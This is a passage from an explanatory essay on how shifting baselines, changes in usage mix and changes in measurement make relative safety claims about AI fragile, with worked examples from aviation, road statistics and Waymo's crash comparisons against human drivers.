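# Moving baselines and the fragility of relative safety claims about AI

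## What it means to say that an AI system is safer than something

A relative safety claim is a statement that a system causes less harm, or no more harm, than something else, called the comparator. A company makes one when it reports that its self-driving cars crash less often than human drivers, and an AI developer makes one when it argues that a new model adds little to what criminals can already find online. The comparator can be a group of people, another system or a state of the world, such as the world before a technology existed. The baseline is the measured value for the comparator.

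AI developers make relative safety claims partly because they lack a better option. In older safety-critical industries, developers usually write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that aircraft and nuclear engineers can build a safety case from the design, because they work to a precise specification and can list the hazards in advance. Developers of generative AI train a model first and discover afterwards what it can do, and they often have no settled right answers to score it against. So they compare it with the people or software already doing the job, which, as Lee and colleagues note, nobody formally certified either. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) give another reason in *Assessing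 Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI. Catastrophes are so rare and so dependent on circumstances that nobody can reliably estimate their absolute probability, but a comparison may still be meaningful. Such comparisons also predate AI. European transport regulation has a principle called GAMAB, French initials for "globally at least as good", under which a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

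A relative safety claim is fragile because it can become false even when the AI system hasn't changed.

### Seven parts, and what happens when one is missing

A complete claim specifies the system, the comparator and the harm counted. It also specifies the exposure (the amount of use over which the harm is counted, in miles, messages or users) and the usage mix (the shares of easy and risky situations within that use). Finally, it includes the period and the measuring instrument, which is the test, reporting system or panel of judges that produced the numbers.

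Take the familiar claim that flying is safer than driving. In Britain in the 1990s the death rates looked like this:

| Exposure | Deaths by air, per billion | Deaths by car, per billion | Air divided by car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kilometres | 0.05 | 3.1 | 0.016 |
| Hours | 30.8 | 130 | 0.24 |
| Journeys | 117 | 40 | 2.9 |

Flying was about sixty times safer per kilometre but nearly three times as deadly per journey. All three rows are correct, so the claim that flying is safer is neither true nor false until it specifies the measure of exposure.

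How the risks of driving and flying compare depends largely on which trips people take, since most car journeys are short and no flight is. American Scientist's *Flying and Driving after the September 11 Attacks* put the risk of death on a nonstop flight with a major US airline at 78.6 in a billion, and the risk of driving one kilometre on the safest roads at 4.4 in a billion. On those figures, the two risks are equal for a drive of about 18 kilometres, while a 100-kilometre drive is almost six times as risky as a nonstop flight and an 800-kilometre drive is about 45 times as risky.

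The choice of what to compare against matters as much. Researchers at Embry-Riddle, an American aeronautical university, calculated in 2026 that US commercial aviation had about one death per 90.9 billion passenger miles. A Seattle Times report on their study, carried by AviationPros, puts road deaths at 9.9 per 100 billion miles on highway buses and 690 in cars and light trucks. Flying is therefore about nine times safer than road travel by bus and more than 600 times safer than road travel by car. The definition of "flying" matters too, because the study covers US commercial flights and leaves out international travel, for which its lead author found too little reliable data.

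The comparison also depends on the period chosen. MIT's *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* (2024) gives a worldwide risk of one death per 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 and one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a 39-fold improvement. The choice of which harm to count can reverse the verdict. According to the same AviationPros report, airlines worldwide had 51 accidents in 2025 against 54 in 2024, on more flights, yet the fatality risk rose from 0.06 to 0.17 per million flights. The statistician Arnold Barnett, in *Measure for Measure*, sees no consensus on how best to measure the risk of flying. The Wall Street Journal has counted fatal accidents, sometimes per million departures and sometimes per 100,000 flight hours, while Boeing has counted destroyed aircraft per million departures and the US safety board has counted passenger deaths per 100 million passenger miles.

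Road safety is a second everyday example. *US Roads Look a Lot Safer If You Use This Metric* (Zipper, 2026) cites a count of nearly 40,000 people killed on US roads in 2024, almost 12 per 100,000 inhabitants and more than twice the rate in Australia or Israel. But if the residents of one country drive twice as far as those of another and die on the road twice as often, a mile of driving is equally dangerous in both. The rate per inhabitant measures how likely a resident is to die on the road, while the rate per mile measures how dangerous the driving is. The comparator is hard to pin down here too. The International Transport Forum, which produced the count, now publishes its trends for the OECD countries both with and without the United States, because the United States is such an outlier. If the harm is injury instead of death, the instrument also matters, since police records leave out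 crashes that nobody reported and hospital records leave out people who never sought treatment.

AI evaluations have the same gaps. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) adopts the definition of risk from international safety standards, which combines the probability of harm to people with its severity. A typical safety benchmark instead uses a fixed set of test prompts to measure, for example, how often a model refuses bad requests. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives an example of how much the two can differ. Refusal rates were above 0.8 throughout, but users would encounter harmful content an estimated 7 or so times per 100,000 queries for hate and toxicity and about 1,150 times for violence and extremism.

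### Ratios, differences and totals

Let *a* be the system's harm rate and *b* the comparator's, both for the same harm, exposure, usage mix and period. The rate ratio is

R = a / b

and "80% safer" means R = 0.2. The absolute difference is b − a.

Suppose a system causes 2 harms per million uses and its comparator causes 10. The ratio of their harm rates, R, is 0.2, so the system is 80% safer and causes 8 fewer harms per million uses. If the comparator improves to 5 harms per million uses, R rises to 0.4, and the system is only 60% safer and causes 3 fewer harms, although the risk to its users hasn't changed. If the comparator improves to 2, the system is no longer safer.

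Logarithms separate the two sides. Since log R = log a − log b, any change in the ratio splits the same way:

Δ log R = Δ log a − Δ log b

In the example, Δ log a is zero and halving *b* changes log b by −log 2, so log R rises by log 2 and R doubles. The formula also applies when both sides move. If the system had improved from 2 to 1.5 while the comparator went from 10 to 5, R would have risen from 0.2 to 0.3 and the advertised advantage would have dropped from 80% to 70%, even though the system had become a quarter less harmful.

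When the comparator halves its harm rate, R always doubles, but the percentage by which the system is safer falls more if the original claim was modest. A system that was 98% safer becomes 96% safer, which hardly anyone would notice, while a system that was 50% safer loses its whole advantage.

Total risk, the amount of harm in the world, depends on exposure as well as the rate of harm, so neither R nor b − a measures it. If an AI system causes 2 harms per million uses and people use it 500 million times, it causes 1,000 harms. If the comparator causes 10 harms per million uses and people use it 50 million times, it causes 500. The AI system is safer per use but causes twice as many harms because people use it ten times as much.

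Williams and colleagues define marginal risk as the difference in risk relative to a baseline, in contrast to the total amount. If a world without the system would see 1,000 harms a year and a world with it 1,010, the marginal risk is 10 and the total risk is 1,010. This subtraction differs from b − a, which applies when the system replaces its comparator. When a self-driving taxi takes a trip that a human would otherwise have driven, b − a is the harm avoided per trip. A chatbot released into a world of search engines and textbooks adds to them instead of replacing them, so the useful comparison is between the world with the chatbot and the world without it. Several AI companies base their safety policies on marginal risk, so their assessments depend heavily on which world they choose as the baseline.

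### Four causes of movement, and two lookalikes

Return to the claim that fell from 80% to 60% safer. At least six different events could have produced that fall:

| Cause | System rate | Comparator rate | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparator performs differently | 2 | 5 | The same people or product now cause half the harm |
| Different comparator | 2 | 5 | The evaluator switched to a more careful group |
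| Usage mix changes | 4 | 10 | Users took the system into riskier situations; the baseline still describes the old ones |
| Instrument changes | 2 | 5 | New records catch only half of the comparator's harms |
| Sampling noise | 2 | 5 | The comparator's true rate is still 10, and it had a lucky period |
| Real change in the system | 4 | 10 | An update made the system worse |

The ratio is 0.4 in every row, so nobody can infer the cause from the ratio. The first four rows list the causes of movement that matter here. Baseline drift occurs when these causes change the baseline and thereby change the claim.

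The airlines' 39-fold improvement belongs in the first row. A vehicle as safe per trip as the airliners of the 1970s would be 39 times as deadly as the airliners of 2018–2022, though the vehicle itself had not changed.

Someone can switch the comparator without anything else changing. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes AI developers' choice between a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, and one that includes the riskiest models already available. It finds that developers' policies are inconsistent about which baseline they mean. Changes in usage mix are harder to spot, because they shift the system's average even though its behaviour in each kind of situation stays the same. Recomputing both rates with the same mix corrects for this.

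The best direct evidence is for changes in the instrument, though it concerns quality rather than harm. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and pick the better one, call a tie or vote that both are bad. The paper includes only pairs of models whose versions were fixed, which leaves 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in all fourteen pairs that had many votes both early and late, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The rise also appeared when Chen and colleagues compared voters with their own earlier votes, and it remained when they controlled for the language, topic and difficulty of the prompts. The judges had changed, either by raising their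 standards or by looking more closely, but Chen and colleagues cannot tell which.

In the relative verdicts, by contrast, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend through 2024. Algebra shows why one would hope for this. If an instrument registers a fraction k₁ of the system's harms, a, and a fraction k₂ of the baseline's harms, b, the recorded ratio is (k₁a)/(k₂b). The fractions cancel when the same instrument, at the same time, catches the same fraction on both sides. They do not cancel when this year's measurement of the system is compared with a baseline from an old report.

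Keeping a test fixed does not fully solve the problem of moving baselines. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) discusses tests for hate speech, whose forms and targets change in ways that fixed datasets cannot track. A test that was sound when it was written can later become misleading even if its questions stay the same.

Unlike all of these, sampling noise shrinks with more data. If the comparator's true rate is 10 harms per million uses, a sample of one million uses will contain five or fewer harms about one time in fifteen by chance. With only 2 harms on record for the AI system and 10 for the comparator, a rough 95% interval for R runs from 0.04 to 0.9, so the data fit anything from a very large advantage to almost none. With a hundred times the exposure and the same rates, the interval narrows to 0.17–0.23. The problem is acute in air travel, where the Embry-Riddle researchers warn that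 a year without deaths does not mean zero risk and that one crash can shift the figures considerably. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* reports that most AI safety benchmarks give a single number without an interval.

When a safety figure changes, most readers assume that the system itself changed, and sometimes they are right. Lee and colleagues note that many applications run on another company's models, which that company can update without notice. Evaluators can test this explanation by running the old and new versions side by side, on the same tasks and with the same judges. If the two versions score alike, something other than the system caused the figure to change.

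### Pauly's shifting baseline

A well-known early account of how a standard of comparison can shift unnoticed comes from fisheries science. In a short 1995 paper, the biologist Daniel Pauly argued that each generation of fisheries scientists takes the fish stocks it first saw as normal and measures later losses from there. He called this the shifting baseline syndrome. If a stock shrinks by 30% in each of three generations, each generation reports a 30% loss, but only about a third of the original fish remain. Pauly later extended the idea, in an essay for The Solutions Journal, from fisheries to how people judge the world and society around them.

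Official bodies can do the same. *A shifting baseline theory of debates over potential lynx and wolf reintroductions* recounts how, in 2012, a British conservation committee set restoration goals for the Dogger Bank, a protected area in the North Sea. The committee based the goals on data from the previous ten years, although historical records show vast ecological change there since the early nineteenth century.

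The evidence for shifting baseline syndrome is broad but crude. Soga and Gaston (2024), in *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, reviewed 73 studies and could classify 64 measures of what people regard as normal. Older people held the higher baseline in 55 of them. Soga and Gaston counted only the direction of each effect, not its size or statistical significance, and they suspect that fisheries researchers left some null results unpublished.

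The analogy fits AI best where people treat the recent past as proof of what is acceptable. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues, almost as Pauly did, that each generation of systems deployed without catastrophe expands the implicit safety baseline for the next and makes stricter standards harder to justify. This mechanism is plausible, but the support for it comes more from analogy with past accidents than from measurement.

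The analogy with Pauly's baselines fits less well in other respects. His baselines slide downwards and make the present look better than it is, whereas the comparator in the worked example improved and made an unchanged system look worse. Voters on Chatbot Arena also moved the opposite way from Pauly's scientists, with later arrivals harsher from their first recorded vote, a generational effect that took months instead of decades. An evaluator can also switch comparators knowingly, with every old figure to hand, so the baseline can move without anyone forgetting the old one. The most useful difference is that a developer that keeps an old model's weights can test that model again next to the new one, whereas nobody can go back and survey the North Sea of 1800.

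## Safer than which human driver

Driverless cars are the best-measured case of a relative safety claim about AI. Since 2021, companies in the United States have had to report their self-driving cars' crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, and the police have recorded human drivers' crashes for much longer. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, also publishes how many miles its cars drive. Its competitors publish little or no mileage data, so Waymo is the only company whose crash rate outsiders can compare with the human rate.

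The "human driver" in "safer than a human driver" can mean at least four different drivers, and a car can be safer than one of them without being safer than the others.

### Four human drivers

Most headlines compare driverless cars with everyone who drives in the same area, a benchmark researchers call the status quo. This group includes drunk drivers, people looking at their phones and people in very old cars, in their actual proportions. The comparison is used to estimate how many crashes there would have been if ordinary local drivers had covered the same miles. Waymo uses it for its published results, partly because police records and traffic counts cover whole populations, and hardly anyone records how many miles particular kinds of driver cover.

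A narrower comparison is with people who drive recent car models, which usually have better safety features. It is meant to show how much of the automated car's safety advantage would remain if everyone else had a modern car too.

Waymo also tests how well its software avoids collisions by comparing it with an idealised driver that it calls NIEON, for "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict". This driver is sober, alert and already looking at the danger as it develops. For each situation, Waymo assesses whether this driver would have avoided the crash, so the comparison requires no mileage figures.

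Turning an unimpaired driver into a crash rate is much harder. If *b* is the crash rate of all drivers, *f* the share of crashes that happen to impaired or distracted drivers, and *m* the share of miles they drive, then the rate for everyone else is

b × (1 − f) / (1 − m)

Police reports give a rough idea of *f*, but *m* is mostly guesswork. Suppose, for illustration, that impaired and distracted drivers had 40% of the crashes. If they drove 10% of the miles, the other drivers' rate would be 0.67*b*, and if they drove 20%, it would be 0.75*b*. A system 82% safer than all drivers would then be 73% or 76% safer than those other drivers. Even they don't quite match the NIEON driver, because no real person always watches the right spot.

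A fourth benchmark, the "careful and competent" human driver, comes from British law. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must draw up safety principles that aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as such drivers. According to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, the phrase is already the legal benchmark for judging human drivers. The Act therefore compares a vehicle's driving with how well the law expects a person to drive.

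The government published the draft principles on 17 June 2026 in a consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026). The deadline is 9 September, according to *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, a briefing by the law firm CMS. The draft treats the careful and competent driver as better than the average driver, because the average includes capable drivers who are drunk, distracted or careless. It lists ten principles, mostly about behaviour, such as keeping control of the vehicle, anticipating hazards and obeying traffic law, but gives no crash rate for the careful and competent driver.

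Officials considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but left it out because Britain has too few self-driving vehicles to produce statistically meaningful numbers soon, some police forces have had trouble with their collision data, and crash statistics become available only after the government has authorised a vehicle. Under the tenth principle, however, the human drivers used in a safety comparison should be sufficiently representative of British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. A comparison with everyone on the road, such as Waymo's headline one, would not meet that condition by itself.

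The Act's second aim is for British roads to be safer with self-driving vehicles than they would be without them. This is a comparison with the status quo, so the Act contains two comparators. "Careful and competent" is open to interpretation. The Dutch vehicle authority, which is working on a similar test for automated lane keeping, defines such a driver as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

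None of these is a taxi or ride-hailing driver, the person a robotaxi most directly replaces. Waymo would like to compare its cars with such drivers too, but it knows of no public data that cover their crashes and miles across a wide range of outcomes.

### Waymo's figures

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Over those miles, Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The rate ratio R is therefore 0.18, a reduction of 82%. The reduction is also 82% for crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle. For crashes with a serious injury or a death it is 95%, but that figure is based on only about 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Its 95% interval, which accounts only for chance, is roughly 85% to 99%. Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths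 because its cars have not yet driven enough miles for one.

To get its own rate, Waymo counts every crash with a reported injury to anyone, inside or outside its car and regardless of fault, in the crash reports it files with NHTSA. For the human baseline, it uses police-recorded crashes and official mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. It then weights the baseline towards the parts of each city where its own cars drive most and raises the baseline injury figure to allow for unreported crashes.

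The comparison also depends on whether crashes or crashed vehicles are counted. Waymo counts crashed vehicles per mile. When two human drivers collide, there is one crash but two crashed vehicles, and official mileage includes the miles of both. A robotaxi company counts only its own cars and miles. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a driverless fleet's crashed-vehicle rate with the 1.9 figure would make the fleet look almost 80% more dangerous than human drivers even if it were equally safe.

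The results vary a great deal between cities. The last column of this table removes the correction for unreported crashes:

| Area | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | Human baseline | Reduction | Reduction without the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 58% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 85% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 49% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 76% |
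| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% | 81% |
| All | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 74% |

Most of the variation between cities comes from the human crash rate. Waymo's injury rate in its worst city is 1.7 times the rate in its best, while the human baseline in San Francisco is 3.4 times the baseline in Phoenix. Waymo's cars have more injury crashes per mile in San Francisco than in Phoenix, yet the safety claim is much stronger in San Francisco. San Francisco accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but 54% of the injury crashes that human drivers would have had over the same distance. Without San Francisco, the overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 73%.

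### Crashes that nobody reports

Waymo must report every injury crash, and ordinary drivers often don't. NHTSA estimates that 32% of human injury crashes never reach the police. If *p* is the rate in police records and *u* the share of crashes missing from them, the corrected baseline is

b = p / (1 − u)

Waymo's corrected baseline of 3.77 therefore implies a recorded rate of about 2.56 (3.77 × 0.68). The reduction relative to that rate is about 74% (1 − 0.67/2.56).

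The 74% figure assumes that people report every injury crash, so some correction is clearly right, but its size is less certain. NHTSA's estimate combines police and insurance data with a national telephone survey. Waymo acknowledges that reporting may differ between cities and that it can't easily put a confidence interval on the estimate. The reduction would be 79% if only 20% of injury crashes went unreported, and 87% if half did. Removing the correction lowers the claimed reduction by 16 percentage points in Los Angeles but only 5 in San Francisco, because the correction matters most where the advantage is smallest.

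Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, call the method reasonable but point out that it assumes the crashes people do not report to the police resemble the minor ones that self-driving companies have to report. Waymo applies no correction to the airbag figures, so they offer a partial check. They show the same 82% reduction, though for a different kind of crash.

### The insurers' study

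Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger did their study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund. They handled the reporting problem by removing from the driverless record the crashes that an ordinary driver would not have reported, rather than by adding missing crashes to the human record.

The researchers began with 1,692 reports to NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024, covering Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and other companies. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then discarded those that happened off public roads, those in which a person was driving, and those that were not really crashes, such as running over small debris, which left 736. They read the written account of each and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. A deployed airbag always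 counted, but an injury complaint from someone who then left the scene generally did not. They answered "yes" for 80 incidents, "maybe" for 79 and "no" for 577.

This judgement determines the result. Waymo's driverless cars drove about 50 million miles and account for 372 of the 736 incidents. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles.

| Waymo incidents counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
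|---|---|---|---|
| All | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| "Yes" and "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

The middle row shows the published result. Teoh and colleagues counted every "maybe" as a crash to avoid understating the driverless cars' crash rate. They also checked their judgements against the NHTSA reports, which noted police involvement in 68% of the "yes" incidents, 42% of the "maybe" ones and 16% of the "no" ones. So the sorting was sensible but far from exact, and it probably included more crashes than police records of ordinary drivers would have.

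Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 3% higher in Austin, but Waymo had driven only 555,000 miles there and had two crashes, compared with the 1.9 expected at the human rate. Two crashes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about an eighth of the human rate to almost four times that rate. The Austin result is therefore almost no evidence about Waymo's safety. Waymo's later figures for the city cover 21 million miles.

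### Why 82% and 68% can both be right

The 68% figure covers every crash serious enough to report to the police, including those that only damaged a car, while Waymo's 82% covers crashes with injuries. When Teoh and colleagues looked at injury crashes alone, they found an 81% reduction.

The IIHS researchers found 0.28 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 1.49 for human drivers. Waymo's own figures are about two and a half times as high for both, so the ratio hardly changes. Waymo reports a higher rate for its own cars mainly because it counts any alleged injury, while the IIHS researchers dropped many slight ones. Its human baseline is higher because the company adds unreported crashes and gives more weight to busy districts.

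That is partly luck, as the individual cities show. For injury crashes, the IIHS rates imply reductions of 81% in Phoenix, 77% in Los Angeles and 76% in San Francisco, where Waymo reports 71%, 65% and 90%. The IIHS figures are based on only 14 Waymo injury crashes in total, so chance could explain some of the gap, but not all of it in San Francisco. There the human injury baseline is 1.27 in the IIHS analysis and 6.71 in Waymo's, or about 4.6 without Waymo's correction. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from geography, because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban region, including Oakland, while Waymo's cars drove mainly in the dense traffic of San Francisco itself.

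Police records probably explain part of the weak 35% result as well. Waymo (2025) notes that Californian police data systematically leave out crashes that only damaged property. The IIHS data fit this, since injury crashes make up 53% of the recorded human crashes in San Francisco but 41% in Austin, where the legal reporting threshold is the same. If San Francisco had Austin's proportion, its human crash rate would be about 3.1 instead of 2.4, and Waymo's advantage would be about 50%. This estimate is rough because the true proportion may differ between the two cities.

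Empty Waymo cars also bias all the injury comparisons, because a human-driven car always has someone in it who can get hurt. In the IIHS sample, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty. Of those 31 crashes, 6 were not classed as damage-only, compared with 15 of the 33 with people on board. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that the reduction in airbag crashes is just as large.

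The claim that Waymo's cars have roughly 80% fewer injury crashes than local drivers holds up well when the method changes, but the figures for single cities do not. The claim also doesn't extend to driverless cars in general. Cruise, a competitor that stopped driverless operations in 2023, had 41 police-reportable driverless crashes in the same data, but no one can calculate a comparable rate without published mileage.

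### Against newer cars

Waymo's cars are modern, and many of the cars in the status quo are not. The reinsurance company Swiss Re, working with Waymo, tested how much this matters by comparing liability insurance claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. Waymo summarises the results:

| Comparator | Fewer property damage claims | Fewer bodily injury claims |
|---|---|---|
| All human-driven vehicles | 88% | 92% |
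| Model years 2018 to 2021 | 86% | 90% |

Comparing Waymo with newer cars instead of the average car barely changes the percentage reductions, because Waymo's advantage was so large to begin with. The rate ratios change proportionally more, from 0.12 to 0.14 for property damage and from 0.08 to 0.10 for injuries. Dividing the first ratio in each pair by the second suggests that the newer cars had about 14% fewer property claims than the average car and 20% fewer injury claims, although rounding makes both estimates imprecise.

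The comparison does not isolate the effect of the car, because people who drive newer cars may also drive differently. It will also become outdated, because the 2018 to 2021 models, the newest group in the study, will be five to eight years old by the end of 2026. A comparison with "the latest cars" would then need a new baseline.

### When human driving changes

Waymo is probably comparing its driving in 2026 with a human baseline from 2022. The data files it released up to September 2025 carry the label "2022 benchmark", and on the page with results through June 2026, Waymo still describes the human data as the same as in its research papers of 2024 and 2025.

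Even a baseline from a fixed year can change. The San Francisco baseline was 7.47 in Waymo's results through December 2025, 7.25 in its results through March 2026 and 6.71 three months later. If the crash year stayed the same, the most likely cause is that Waymo's cars began driving in different places, which changes how the baseline is weighted. Over a longer period, both Waymo's rate and the human baseline rose, but the reported reduction barely changed. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo against 2.80 for humans, an 85% reduction, after 7.1 million miles up to October 2023. By June 2026 Waymo's rate was 63% higher and the baseline 35% higher, yet the reduction had fallen only to 82%. The increases don't only reflect changes in driving, because in October 2024 Waymo widened its definition of an injury crash and started to weight the baseline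 by location.

Even a one-year difference in the baseline can matter. In the IIHS data, the human crash rate in San Francisco fell from 2.72 per million miles in 2023 to 2.03 in 2024, while in Phoenix it rose from 4.56 to 5.55. The number of crashes barely changed in either place, but the official estimate of miles driven rose 29% in San Francisco and fell 18% in Phoenix. Teoh and colleagues suspect a data error or a change in state reporting. Waymo's 2024 crash rate in San Francisco is 31% lower than the human rate for 2024 and 48% lower than the human rate for 2023.

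Real improvements in human driving would also move the baseline, and automatic emergency braking is the obvious candidate. According to Waymo, it prevents about half of rear-end crashes, which make up about a quarter of all crashes. If no car had it now and every car got it, human crashes would fall by about 12%. The injury baseline would then drop from 3.77 to 3.3, and Waymo's reduction from 82% to 80%. The actual effect would be smaller because many cars already have it.

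But this calculation holds Waymo's rate fixed, which is unrealistic because human drivers cause many of Waymo's crashes. Rear-end collisions account for 88 of Waymo's roughly 183 injury crashes. In the IIHS sample, the Waymo was the car in front in 13 of the 15 two-vehicle rear-end crashes. If better brakes halved both the rear-end crashes in the human baseline and those in which someone hits a Waymo from behind, Waymo's injury rate would fall from 0.67 to about 0.53, while the baseline would fall only to about 3.5. Waymo's advantage would grow to about 85% with no change to its software.

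Improvements at intersections would have the opposite effect. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had 404. Halving both numbers would lower the baseline by a fifth but barely change Waymo's rate, so its advantage would shrink to 79%. The effect of a safer human fleet on the claim therefore depends on which types of crash become less common.

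A large enough improvement in road safety would still shrink a self-driving fleet's relative advantage. The British government wants to cut road deaths and serious injuries by 65% from 2022 to 2024 levels by 2035. If it succeeds and traffic stays level, a fleet that was 80% safer than the roads of 2022 to 2024 would be only 43% safer than those of 2035, unless its own crash rate also fell. Some fall is likely, since the IIHS researchers judged that a Waymo car was, or possibly was, the main contributor in only 10 of its 64 crashes.

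## When the system is used for different things than before

The harm rate of an AI system is an average over everything people do with it. If aᵢ is the harm rate for one kind of use and wᵢ is that kind's share of all use, the overall rate is

a = Σ wᵢaᵢ

The shares add up to 1 and together make up the usage mix. The overall rate changes when the system handles some kind of use better or worse. It also changes when people shift from one kind of use to another, even if the system handles each kind exactly as before.

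### Safer at everything and more harmful overall

Suppose a developer sorts the requests its model receives into easy and hard ones, and then replaces the model with a new version:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Harms per 10,000 easy requests | 1 | 0.8 |
| Harms per 10,000 hard requests | 50 | 40 |
| Usage mix, easy/hard | 90/10 | 70/30 |
| Harms per 10,000 requests overall | 5.9 | 12.56 |

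The old model's overall harm rate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 50 = 5.9, and the new model's is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 40 = 12.56. The new model's harm rate is 20% lower on both easy and hard requests, yet its overall rate is more than twice as high, because hard requests cause nearly all the harm and their share of requests has tripled.

This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group disappears or reverses in the combined data. The paradox is named after the British statistician Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951.

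A user who keeps making the same requests is 20% safer with the new model, while a regulator who counts harms per 10,000 requests sees them double. Both findings are correct. The new model may be partly responsible for the increase, in which case the developer can't attribute all of it to users, since people tend to bring harder problems to a system that has become better at solving them.

### Comparing on the same mix

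Standardisation means recomputing both rates with one common set of weights, Wᵢ. If bᵢ is the comparator's harm rate for each kind of use, the standardised rate ratio is

R = Σ Wᵢaᵢ / Σ Wᵢbᵢ

On the old mix, the new model has a rate of 4.72, compared with 5.9 for the old model. On the new mix, the rates are 12.56 and 15.7. The new model's rate is 20% lower in both cases. The observed rate still rose to 2.13 times its earlier value, because the change in mix multiplied it by 2.66 and the change in model multiplied it by only 0.8.

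The weights didn't matter here because the new model improved by the same proportion on both kinds of request. If it improves on everything but by different amounts, the weights affect the size of the advantage but not its direction. If it gets better at some things and worse at others, the weights can decide which model is safer. Suppose the new model causes 0.5 harms per 10,000 easy requests and 52 per 10,000 hard ones:

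| Weights, easy/hard | Old model | New model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old mix, 90/10 | 5.9 | 5.65 | New model 4.2% safer |
| New mix, 70/30 | 15.7 | 15.95 | New model 1.6% less safe |

The two models tie when hard requests make up 20% of use. Calculation can't show which row is correct, because the rows describe different populations of users.

Statisticians who measure inflation have long had the same problem. A Laspeyres index weights prices by what people bought in the base year, while a Paasche index weights them by what people buy now. The two can disagree when some prices rise and others fall. The Fisher index, a common compromise, is the geometric mean of the two. Applied to the table, it would show the new model as 1.4% safer, which hides the fact that the model is worse for the people now using it.

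Standardisation also depends on the categories staying comparable. If the requests labelled "hard" become harder over time, the system's rate for that category rises and the system looks worse than it is. If people start using the system for something the comparator never did, there is no bᵢ for that category, so the formula can't produce an answer.

### Where Waymo drives

Waymo's taxis mostly drive in commercial districts and between dense parts of a city, because that is where passengers want to go. Ordinary drivers cover more of their miles in residential areas, where crashes are less common. A county's average crash rate is therefore the wrong baseline for a robotaxi.

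Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, worked out a correction. The researchers, all at Waymo, divided three counties into cells of about 1.27 square kilometres and calculated the human crash rate in each cell from police records and official traffic estimates. They then averaged those rates, weighting each cell by Waymo's miles there:

dynamic benchmark = Σ mₛλₛ / Σ mₛ

Here mₛ is Waymo's mileage in cell *s* and λₛ is the human crash rate in that cell. This standardisation, weighted by Waymo's mix of miles, estimates how often human drivers would have crashed on Waymo's miles, but not how often Waymo would crash on everyone else's, since its cars drove in only parts of Los Angeles County and of Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix.

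The table gives the factor by which the correction changed each human baseline, using 21.9 million Waymo miles up to June 2024:

| Outcome | San Francisco | Phoenix | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crash | 1.38 | 1.14 | 1.21 |
| Any injury | 1.38 | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| Airbag deployed | 1.32 | 1.12 | 1.24 |
| Serious injury or death | 1.47 | 1.20 | 0.99 |
| Death | 1.10 | 1.16 | 0.93 |

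The figures for deaths are too uncertain to show a difference in any of the three places. For the more common outcomes, ignoring location would have made Waymo look worse than it was.

Waymo's first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco were mostly in the Sunset, a southwestern district with relatively few crashes. The factor was then below 1, so a comparison with the city average would have made Waymo look safer than it was. As the service spread to the busier northeast, the factor rose above 1 and the same comparison became unfair to Waymo. The factor also rose around Phoenix. For police-reported crashes, it was 1.01 for an early fleet that drove only in the suburb of Chandler and 1.14 for the later fleet, which also served downtown Phoenix.

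Waymo adopted the method for its public results in October 2024, with data through July of that year. According to the release notes from Waymo (2025), the baseline rose from 1.45 to 1.71 crashes per million miles for airbag crashes (18%), from 4.72 to 5.77 for police-reported crashes (22%), and from 2.97 to 3.84 for injury crashes (29%). A fleet with a constant rate of one injury crash per million miles would have gone from having 66% fewer injury crashes than human drivers to having 74% fewer.

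### When Waymo drives

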